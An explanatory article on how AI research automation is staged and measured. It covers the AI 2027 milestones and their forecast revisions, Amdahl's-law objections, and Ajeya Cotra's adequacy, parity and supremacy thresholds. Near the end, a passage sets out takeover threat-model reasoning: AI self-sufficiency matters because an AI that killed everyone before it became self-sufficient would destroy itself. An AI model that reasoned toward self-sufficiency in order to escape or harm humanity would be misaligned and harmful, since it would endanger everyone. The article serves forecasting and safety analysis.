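# Stages of AI research automation and their use in forecasting and policy

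## What automating AI research means, and four ways to measure it

AI research automation is the use of artificial intelligence to do parts of the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing research directions. Engineers at the leading AI companies already give coding tasks to their companies' models, which help build the next models. People still do much of the work, though outsiders can't easily tell how much. Developers, forecasters and governments divide the path from AI assistance to AI development without human researchers into stages (or milestones), and attach predictions or obligations to them. Their assessments of current progress often differ, partly because they measure different things.

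The idea of automating AI research dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage at length, including Good's forecast that the machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century and his proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

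Good's forecast failed, but people still make his argument, with a weaker premise. Good assumed a machine better than people at everything, whereas an AI company could get the same loop from a machine that is only good at AI research. Good also described a single stage, the arrival of the machine, and did not discuss the years in which machines do some of the designing and people do the rest.

### The steps of AI research

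Suppose a team suspects that training a model on more worked mathematics would make it reason better. Testing this takes roughly five steps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts four, because it treats coding as part of designing an experiment. Much of the evidence on which steps are hard to automate comes from Owen's interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI, reported in *Automation of AI R&D* (2024).

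1. The team generates ideas and ranks them. It always has more ideas than computing power to test them, so somebody must decide that the mathematics data deserves a trial and a dozen other ideas do not. Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time on this kind of planning but thought it crucial to a project's productivity.

2. It designs an experiment: which models to compare, how large, on what measure. The interviewees disagreed about how formulaic this is. An adviser can hand a student a project idea to execute, which suggests that some of it can be delegated.

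3. It writes the code, builds the dataset and fixes the bugs. This takes a lot of time, and the interviewees rated writing prototypes and debugging among the easier things to automate.

4. It runs the training and watches it. A large run spreads over many machines, any of which can fail. Much of the watching is repetitive, though Chan and colleagues note that big runs also call for rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

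5. It analyses the results. Did the model improve because of the mathematics, or because the new data happened to be cleaner? Interviewees put this with high-level planning among the hardest steps, since it takes deep reasoning about a situation nobody has met before.

The first and last steps, and part of the second, depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. These choices can't be graded against known correct answers, because the value of a research direction may become clear only after months of work, and nobody learns what the rejected ideas would have yielded. Code is easier to grade, because a computer can check whether a program runs or a bug recurs, and can do so for thousands of attempts without a person looking at any of them. Monitoring falls in between. Software can easily detect a crashed run, but it may take an experienced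 person to notice that a run is learning the wrong thing without crashing.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls a task "messy" if it is vaguely specified, needs a lot of context, involves other people or has no clear measure of success. Test designers mostly avoid messy tasks because clean ones are easier to score, so the best measurements cover the part of AI research where AI was likely to do well anyway.

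Events since 2024 have matched the interviewees' ranking of the steps better than most of the dates they predicted. The two most optimistic interviewees expected that within five years AI agents (systems that act on a computer over many steps) would implement experiments from plain-language descriptions. About two years later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text OpenAI's research agents produced. That measure probably understates how much planning the agents do, since a decision takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

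### Four yardsticks

Someone who wants to mark stages along this path can look at four things.

Capability is what a system can do when tested under stated conditions. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Capability tests are repeatable, and they give early notice because a system can do a task before anyone relies on it. However, Chan and colleagues doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into productivity, because tools can be hard to fit into real work. They also note that most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out how researchers choose ideas.

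Autonomy is how much of a task or process a system carries out without human decisions or correction. It is different from capability, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI's data show that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that its agents completed successfully, over half involved at least one human intervention. Scoring only the finished work would count all of these as successes, even though the agents completed fewer than half of them alone. A system can also be highly autonomous but have limited capability. Owen describes AutoML, a family of methods that fully automate narrow steps such as choosing a model's settings. These methods can do very little else, and much of their success owes nothing to modern neural networks. Autonomy also depends on permission, which a manager can quickly grant or withdraw without changing the model.

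The third measure is how much human labour AI replaces. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But some of what agents do is work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the ratio doesn't imply that they had replaced three quarters of the staff's work. For example, one company employee who attended the Georgetown workshop was using AI to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself. Chan and colleagues propose steadier measures, such as researcher headcount and how researchers spend their time.

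The remaining measure is pace, probably the one most people care about. Its natural unit is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than it would without it. The pace without AI help is hard to know, since no company runs a second copy of itself without AI. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of computing power had also grown a great deal, and it expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures. Owen had made a similar point two years earlier, that saving hours on tasks need not make projects faster.

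### An invented laboratory

In this invented example, a laboratory's staff work on one project at a time. Before they had AI, a project took 50 working days: 5 to choose the idea and plan the experiment, 10 to write the code, 25 to run the training and 10 to analyse the results. The training needed only about 5 days of human attention, so a project took about 30 days of staff time.

The laboratory then adopts an AI system that writes 90% of its code. Coding now takes 2 days, which the staff spend instructing the system and reviewing its output. Nothing else changes, so the project takes 42 days instead of 50, a progress multiplier of 50/42, or about 1.19.

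The general rule here is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Coding took a fifth of the project's time and became five times faster, so the multiplier is 1 / (0.8 + 0.04), again about 1.19. Instant coding would raise it only to 1.25. Even if every human step became instant, the multiplier would stop at 2, because the training runs alone take 25 days. To exceed 2, the laboratory needs more computing power, shorter runs, or fewer runs wasted on poor ideas, and avoiding poor ideas depends on research taste.

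Suppose an outsider wants to know which stage the laboratory has reached: assistance, partial automation, near-full automation, or full automation.

| Yardstick | What the outsider finds | Stage it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system passes nine in ten tests built from day-long coding tasks | Near-full automation, at least of engineering |
| Human labour replaced | Staff time per project falls from 30 days to 22, or by 27% | Partial automation |
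| Autonomy | Staff set every task and approve every change | Assistance |
| Pace | The progress multiplier is 1.19 | Barely on the path |

None of these readings is wrong. Even within one measure, the result depends on the unit. AI has replaced 90% of the labour when measured by share of code written, but about a quarter when measured by staff time.

The table also doesn't show how the laboratory's progress will change, because a multiplier of 1.19 is compatible with all four scenarios that Toner and colleagues describe. The most dramatic begins with a boost of about 20%, then AI takes over an ever larger share of the work and the multiplier climbs to 10, then 100, then 1,000. In the second, automation keeps spreading, but each round of effort yields too little to sustain the next, and capabilities level off. In the third, the steps that AI cannot do limit overall progress, as in the invented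 laboratory. In the fourth, researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that only they can do, so people remain central even though progress may be very fast. The workshop's participants could not agree on which to expect, and Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not settle the question in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence.

Pace could also increase sooner than the other measures. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic and objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also considered the staff survey behind the argument weak evidence, in part because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. A scheme that responds only when AI has replaced human researchers would miss this earlier acceleration.

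### The levels of driving automation

The best-known staged scheme for automation concerns cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its six levels in January 2014. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), gives them new plain-language descriptions. At Level 0 there is no automation. At Level 1 the system supports the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. The driver supervises throughout at both levels. At Level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the car drives itself under defined conditions and nobody needs to be ready to take over. At Level 5 it can drive itself in all conditions in which people can drive.

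The levels describe how a design divides the driving between person and system, not how well the car drives. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the previous edition, states that manufacturers assign levels according to what they intend, and that no complete set of tests could verify a level. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver is ready to intervene, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still has the role of taking over.

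A higher level also doesn't mean better technology. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on enclosed courses, count as Level 4. A car that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather but sometimes needs a person to take over is only Level 3, though its engineers faced a much harder problem. SAE International therefore asks for both the level of any feature at Levels 1 to 4 and the conditions under which it is meant to work.

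Driving levels are a measure of autonomy. AutoML is comparable to the shuttle because it runs unattended, but only within a restricted setting. An autonomy level for AI research means little unless we also know which research it covers, at what scale and with what checks. AI research differs from driving in two ways. Driving stays much the same as cars take it over, but AI research may change as AI takes over parts of it. AI research can also produce better AI, whereas a car doesn't produce a better car by driving itself, so driving levels don't need a measure of pace.

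### What stages are for

Governments adopted the levels of driving automation anyway, because a shared vocabulary is useful even when it measures less than people suppose. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, US federal guidance in 2016 made manufacturers responsible for determining their vehicles' level, and the road-safety regulator would advise them if it disagreed. Stages of AI research automation have three main uses, which need different measures.

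One use of stages is to put dates on forecasts. Unlike a vague prediction such as "AI will transform research", a named stage can be reached on a particular day, if its author has said what would count as reaching it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one such forecast, a staff researcher's model of the time until near-full automation of AI research. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how fast AI moves from engineering tasks to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and finally to setting strategy. They also warn that evidence about the highest levels may appear only shortly before full automation.

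Another purpose is to trigger a safeguard. As AI takes over more of the research, people may understand and control less of it, and faster progress would leave them less time to notice a problem and respond. A company can commit in advance to adding protections at a given stage. It usually defines that stage as a capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability at which its policy calls for action. Capability suits this purpose because it gives the earliest warning. Hiring figures would be a poor trigger because a company might sideline its researchers well before the change showed in its headcount.

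The third is to tell the public how far automation has progressed. OpenAI argues that governments should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. For now, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer, and the companies choose which measure to report. The invented laboratory could truthfully announce either that AI writes 90% of its code or that AI has made its research about a fifth faster.

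## The AI 2027 milestones: from superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to put dates on these stages. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027, and in one of the two endings the company has superintelligence by December. Kokotajlo, the lead author, previously worked at OpenAI.

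The calculations are in two supplements. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company would first have an AI that codes better than its best engineer. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes this happens in March 2027 and estimates how long the remaining milestones would take. It defines each milestone by capability, then uses the pace of progress to estimate the time to the next one.

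### Four definitions

1. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than people. A company has one when 5% of its computing budget could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Coding includes implementing experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first.

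2. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions on speed and number of copies, but for the whole job of the best human AI researcher. That includes choosing the experiments.

3. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher. "Vastly" means that its lead over the superhuman AI researcher is twice the lead that the superhuman AI researcher has over an automated version of the company's median researcher. The conditions on speed and copies still apply.

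4. An artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its lead over the best professional in a field is twice the best professional's lead over the median one.

Suppose a company has 200 research engineers. With a superhuman coder, it could use 5% of its computing power to run 6,000 agents, each doing in one day what would take its best engineer 30 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5% because they expected companies to be using roughly that share for research automation by then.

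The third definition measures a gap in units of human skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the value of researchers' work follows a lognormal distribution, in which equal steps in skill multiply that value by equal factors, so they count gaps in doublings. To estimate the human gap, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person rather than its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times faster, or 3.25 times if only research taste differed.

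A factor of 3.25 is about 1.7 doublings. Doubling that to 3.4 gives a factor of 3.25², or about 10.6. A superintelligent AI researcher would therefore be roughly ten times as good at choosing experiments as the best human, not just twice as good.

A company could check for a superhuman coder fairly directly by giving the system and its best engineers the same jobs and comparing the time and cost. Checking for a superhuman AI researcher would take longer, because somebody would have to judge the value of months of research. No human is comparable to a superintelligent AI researcher, so an evaluator would have to extend the scale beyond the human range, using a unit based on eight people's guesses.

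### Dating the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends the trend in time horizons. They measured the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than usual. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes on this measure. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run trend of about seven months and the faster recent trend of 3.5 months.

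Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if measured on real work against the best humans, but he converted this to ten years to account for METR's test tasks and its way of timing people.

A simplified version of the calculation ignores the uncertainty and counts 2,000 working hours to a year. Jurkovic's 1.5 months is then 250 hours, a thousand times longer than 15 minutes, so the horizon must double ten times, which takes 45 months, from March 2025 to December 2028. Lifland's ten years requires just over 16 doublings, which takes until spring 2031.

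Both dates are much earlier if the doublings get faster over time. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, because going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new skill than going from one day to two. They modeled this case by making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on, and never add up to more than 45 months, so an AI reaches any horizon, even a million years, by the end of 2028. It meets Lifland's ten-year requirement in spring 2028 instead of 2031, so the speed-up changes the date more than the disagreement over the required horizon does.

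Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for the system to become fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release, and accounted for AI speeding up the work along the way. Both got a median of 2027. A second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scores, and added up the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as large codebases and vague instructions. This method gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

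Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic fully believed the models. After taking other considerations into account, Lifland gave a median of 2030 and Jurkovic 2028, while three professional forecasters from FutureSearch arrived at 2033. The scenario still used March 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later. Because the distribution has a long tail of later dates, a forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI will probably arrive after it.

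### From the superhuman coder to superintelligence

Estimating each later date requires two numbers. The first is the human-only time, or how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, given a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power. The second is the progress multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland define as the number of weeks of work without post-2024 AI that would equal one week with it. The multiplier covers only software progress (algorithms and data), not gains from bigger training runs.

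| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next | Calendar years to the next | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 0.3 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | April 2028 |

The calendar times don't quite add up to the dates because medians of uncertain quantities can't simply be added. The table still illustrates the main claim that well over a century of human research fits into about a year.

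For the step from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the field will have accumulated about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, when an AI first matches the company's median researcher. People alone would then need another 5 years to reach the superhuman AI researcher, bringing the total to 15 years, or 1.5 times the earlier amount.

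The next gap is twice as large by definition. AI 2027 also assumes that every doubling of cumulative effort yields the same number of doublings in skill, so cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves 18.75, or about 19 years of human-only work.

With a constant multiplier of 25, 19 years of work would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. But the multiplier climbs to 250 as the AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland let it rise exponentially, and their simulation divides each slice of human-only time by the multiplier at that moment. If *H* is the human-only time, and *a* and *b* are the multipliers at the start and end, the calendar time is

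*H* / ln(*b*/*a*) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*).

For *H* = 19, *a* = 25 and *b* = 250, this comes to 0.3 years, or three and a half months, the same as the median of their simulation.

The inputs are much less certain than the formula. If the earlier step took people 10 years instead of 5, a case Kokotajlo and Lifland also work through, the human-only time would be 60 years instead of 19, and the calendar time would be nearly a year. Their 80% range for this step is about two weeks to 56 years.

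The multipliers are also mostly informed guesses. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods. The first multiplied together all the ways such a system could speed up research and gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The second started from researchers working 30 times faster, who would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. An informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted downward, suggested that such a shortage would cut progress to about 22% of its normal rate, reducing the 30-fold speed-up to about 7. Allowing for more copies, better researchers and less diversity raised this to 26. The third method adjusted a survey of five current and former employees of AI companies and gave 24. They settled on 25.

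AI 2027 multiplies the earlier multiplier of 25 by a tenfold skill gap, taken from a survey of eight of its authors' friends, to get 250. For superintelligence, it multiplies again by 8, a factor lowered by judgement. An error in the 25 therefore carries through to both later multipliers.

### The objection from Amdahl's law

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, made the most direct criticism within weeks. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), he argued that speed-ups this large are possible only if AI accelerates practically every detail of the research process. The hypothetical laboratory in the previous section faced a mild form of this limit, since its multiplier could never exceed 2.

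If coding is instead 60% of the work and becomes 30 times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/30), or about 2.4. Infinitely fast coding would raise this only to 2.5. To reach a multiplier of 25, the work that AI cannot speed up must be under 4% of the total. To reach 2,000, it must be under 0.05%, or about one hour in a working year.

How, then, do Kokotajlo and Lifland get a multiplier of 5 from a system that only codes? They agree that even a 100-fold speed-up in coding would give much less than a 100-fold speed-up in research. But they expect cheap coding to make the other steps more productive too:

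- A company could give its most important team all of its computing power for a while, because the chips would no longer sit idle while the team writes code. They put this at a factor of 1.5 to 3.
- Teams could redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2 to 2).
- Agents could catch bugs before they ruin a run, and stop runs early (1.2 to 2).
- Experiments could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5).
- Against this, the agents would all be copies with the same blind spots (0.8 to 1).

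Together these factors come to about 5.8, which they rounded down to 5 after weighing other considerations. Amdahl's formula omits these effects because it assumes that the steps that aren't automated stay the same. The list is a fair answer for a multiplier of 5, but each factor is a guess, and the same kind of list produced the multiplier of 417 that they rejected.

AI 2027 relies on research taste for its bigger multipliers. An AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments can greatly speed up progress even if it can't help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to cap the gain at 2, but progress can go far faster than that if each experiment the AI picks is worth ten ordinary ones. Newman replied that research consists of many different activities, including collecting data and designing evaluations, and that better choices won't compensate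 for every bottleneck. He also thought AI would probably develop such taste well after it became skilled at implementation.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had no part in writing *AI 2027*, changed Newman's mind in the comments on his post. Greenblatt proposed reading each milestone as a statement about the weakest skill that would otherwise limit progress. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat human researchers at the whole job, so a system wouldn't qualify if some neglected task still slowed everything down. Another commenter, who had helped write the forecast, rejected the Amdahl objection for the same reasons. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman withdrew his claim that the law would limit progress after each milestone, but said he still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe.

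The reply answers the objection about the multiplier but raises a new one about the date. Newman noted that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably need to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision, and a company would have to build that without a superhuman AI researcher to help.

It also makes the milestone harder to predict. If the weakest skill determines when the milestone is reached, impressive results on the strong skills are poor evidence of how much is left, and published tests mostly cover the strong ones. Nobody can track the weakest skill without knowing what it is, and Newman knew of no public list of everything that goes into producing a better model. One of the scenario's developers told him that thinking through the sub-tasks had not seemed a great use of time.

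Lifland was relaxed about this because he expects AI skills to advance more evenly than Newman does. A coding project that takes months is vague and has few checkable results along the way, so an AI that can handle it must already have much of the judgement that research needs. If he is right, progress on long coding projects is a good early sign of progress in other skills, and the missing list matters less. If skills advance unevenly, a company could look close to the milestone for years without reaching it.

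Newman suggested watching whether modest speed-ups spread to more and more research tasks while the need for supervision shrinks. A company could track this, and a stall would be evidence against the forecast, but the trend wouldn't show how far away the milestone was. Newman also couldn't name an indicator for the huge gains that are supposed to come from better research taste. So on the weakest-skill reading, people could recognise the milestone once it arrived, because adding human researchers would no longer help, but they could at best infer from trends that it was approaching.

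### A disclaimer and a new set of milestones

In May 2025, after criticism of AI 2027's timelines model, Lifland moved the model's time-horizon median from 2027 to 2029. In December 2025, both supplements gained a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement also received a correction that month. Its code had overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. For example, if the multiplier was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, it should have been 1.87 halfway, but the code produced 3.06. The mistake moved the model's median by about nine months.

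On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both supplements with a single model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

The milestones also changed. The first is now the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland describes the old superhuman coder as similar but somewhat stronger. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The superhuman AI researcher milestone keeps its name, but now arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

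These definitions replace the 5% of computing power and the 30-fold speeds with a staffing decision. This is closer to measuring how much human labour AI can replace, and it is easier to understand. It also avoids the weakest-skill problem, since a company that still needed people for one vital task wouldn't lay them off. But no company will actually face the choice, because companies use engineers and AI together. Outsiders therefore can't observe which a company would prefer, and its staff can only guess.

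Forecasts of the Automated Coder's arrival based on time horizons also proved fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The note recommended more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds people up.

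By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had largely accepted this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of their method assumes that uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI has no effect, grows exponentially.

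In AI Futures Project's August post, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles, uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, ending in May 2028. The starting value is the weakest of the three estimates. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, starting from 4 gives September 2027 and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. This range of two and a half years is still much narrower than 2028 to 2049.

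Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about what follows, most of all about how quickly AI will improve at research taste. According to AI Futures Project, changing only this parameter to Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model increases the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

### The forecast against events

The scenario's first milestone isn't due until March 2027, so events can't yet confirm or refute it, but its predictions for 2025 can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its quantitative predictions with what had happened and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, with more data, they put the pace at 70–90%.

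At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, citing faster growth in time horizons and the rapid spread of coding agents. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought necessary for this milestone from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

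Some of the scenario's details have held up well. It put Chinese developers about six months behind OpenBrain, and AI Futures Project estimated the real gap at about seven months. The early-2026 chapter was about the automation of coding, which the group reasonably calls "very on-point". The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the group doubted that the leading American companies had reached OpenBrain's level of security in the scenario.

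In August, AI's acceleration of AI research was one of the measures furthest behind schedule, but within three months it appeared to be ahead. In early November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusually close access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a progress multiplier of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. They wrote that the model had been wrong and that they could not yet say why.

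The 1.7 figure is uncertain. At the bottom of METR's range, the same attribution would give a multiplier of only about 1.2. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it, and METR said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The August and November verdicts also used different evidence, so part of the apparent jump may be a change in measurement. Still, the whole takeoff forecast depends on the multiplier, so if it is ahead of schedule, that matters more than being behind on benchmarks.

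The estimate also bears on Newman's worry. Mowshowitz (2026), summarising METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes more cautiously that a twofold speed-up from extra AI labour rules out the strongest claims about computing power as a bottleneck. He argues that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, which he had always thought more plausible. The forecast depends on a multiplier of 25 and then 250, but experience so far extends only to about 2.

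As of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their simple extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit the multiplier of 1.7, gives February 2027. Several of the methods start from METR's estimate and others use Anthropic's own figures, so much of the evidence concerns a single company, and the agreement between methods is weaker support than it appears.

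Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has long argued for later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

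## Ajeya Cotra's six milestones and Jack Clark's single one

The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone depends on whether a company would rather lose its software engineers or its AI. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, has extended this kind of comparison to all of AI research and to the factories and power plants that support it.

She started with a single test. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI research would be almost fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks. She gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2026. She admitted that the 25% was arbitrary, and in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, published in Planned Obsolescence that spring, she proposed three thresholds that don't need a chosen number:

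- Adequacy is the first time AI could keep a field producing anything at all without people, however slowly.
- Parity is the first time that removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first time that removing the people would increase output.

Cotra thinks the choice of definition matters most to people who expect powerful AI soon, because changing the definition can double or triple a timeline of only a few years.

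Cotra argues that no major sector of the economy has ever reached adequacy. If nobody could do any farm work, the tractors would sit idle and output would fall by 100%. If farmers lost their machines instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Farming is highly automated when measured by how much human labour has been replaced, but it hasn't reached the first milestone by Cotra's measure.

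Her example of supremacy is chess, where a computer playing alone now easily beats a human-computer team unless the human accepts every move the computer suggests. Chess can also illustrate the other two thresholds. A chess program is adequate once it can play a whole game unaided, even if it nearly always loses. It reaches parity when a human-computer team would lose more games without the program than without the human. At that point, the human may still prevent many losses by catching serious mistakes. The program reaches supremacy only when the human's advice makes the results worse.

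The thresholds can be far apart in AI research. In a hypothetical example, a company's rate of progress is 100 with both its staff and its AI.

| Threshold just crossed | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 21 | 20 |
| Cotra's January test | 76 | 10 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 5 |

At parity, this company would still lose 79% of its progress if it fired everyone. Cotra describes her January test as somewhat beyond parity, but with figures like these it is far beyond parity.

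### Research and production

Cotra applies the thresholds to two domains, AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones. AI production covers chips, chip factories, the makers of their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems. She expects these two domains to set the pace for the rest of the economy.

The split between research and production matters because an AI that no longer needs human researchers may still need people for physical jobs such as electrical work. In another January post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that, together with its supporting infrastructure, could keep making copies of itself if every human died. Better software would let more copies run on the same chips for a while, but eventually the AI systems would have to mine quartz, make chips and build power plants.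 Self-sufficiency matters to Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, because an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. Self-sufficiency roughly corresponds to adequacy in production.

Cotra expects adequacy in research within a couple of years and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. Parity could follow a couple of years later, around 2030, and supremacy within another year. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, she had put the automation of AI research in the early 2030s.

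Cotra thinks adequacy is close because agents can already run for a long time, direct other agents and leave each other notes, and because large projects tend to divide into smaller ones. In March she suggested in Planned Obsolescence that if agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work for others. She doubted this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Her best guess in the spring was that a company run by agents alone would get stuck within weeks.

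The last step is short because parity would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. Cotra expects the resulting systems to learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and run a chip factory. Automating production would then mostly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. She thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not within ten. She gave it a 2.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

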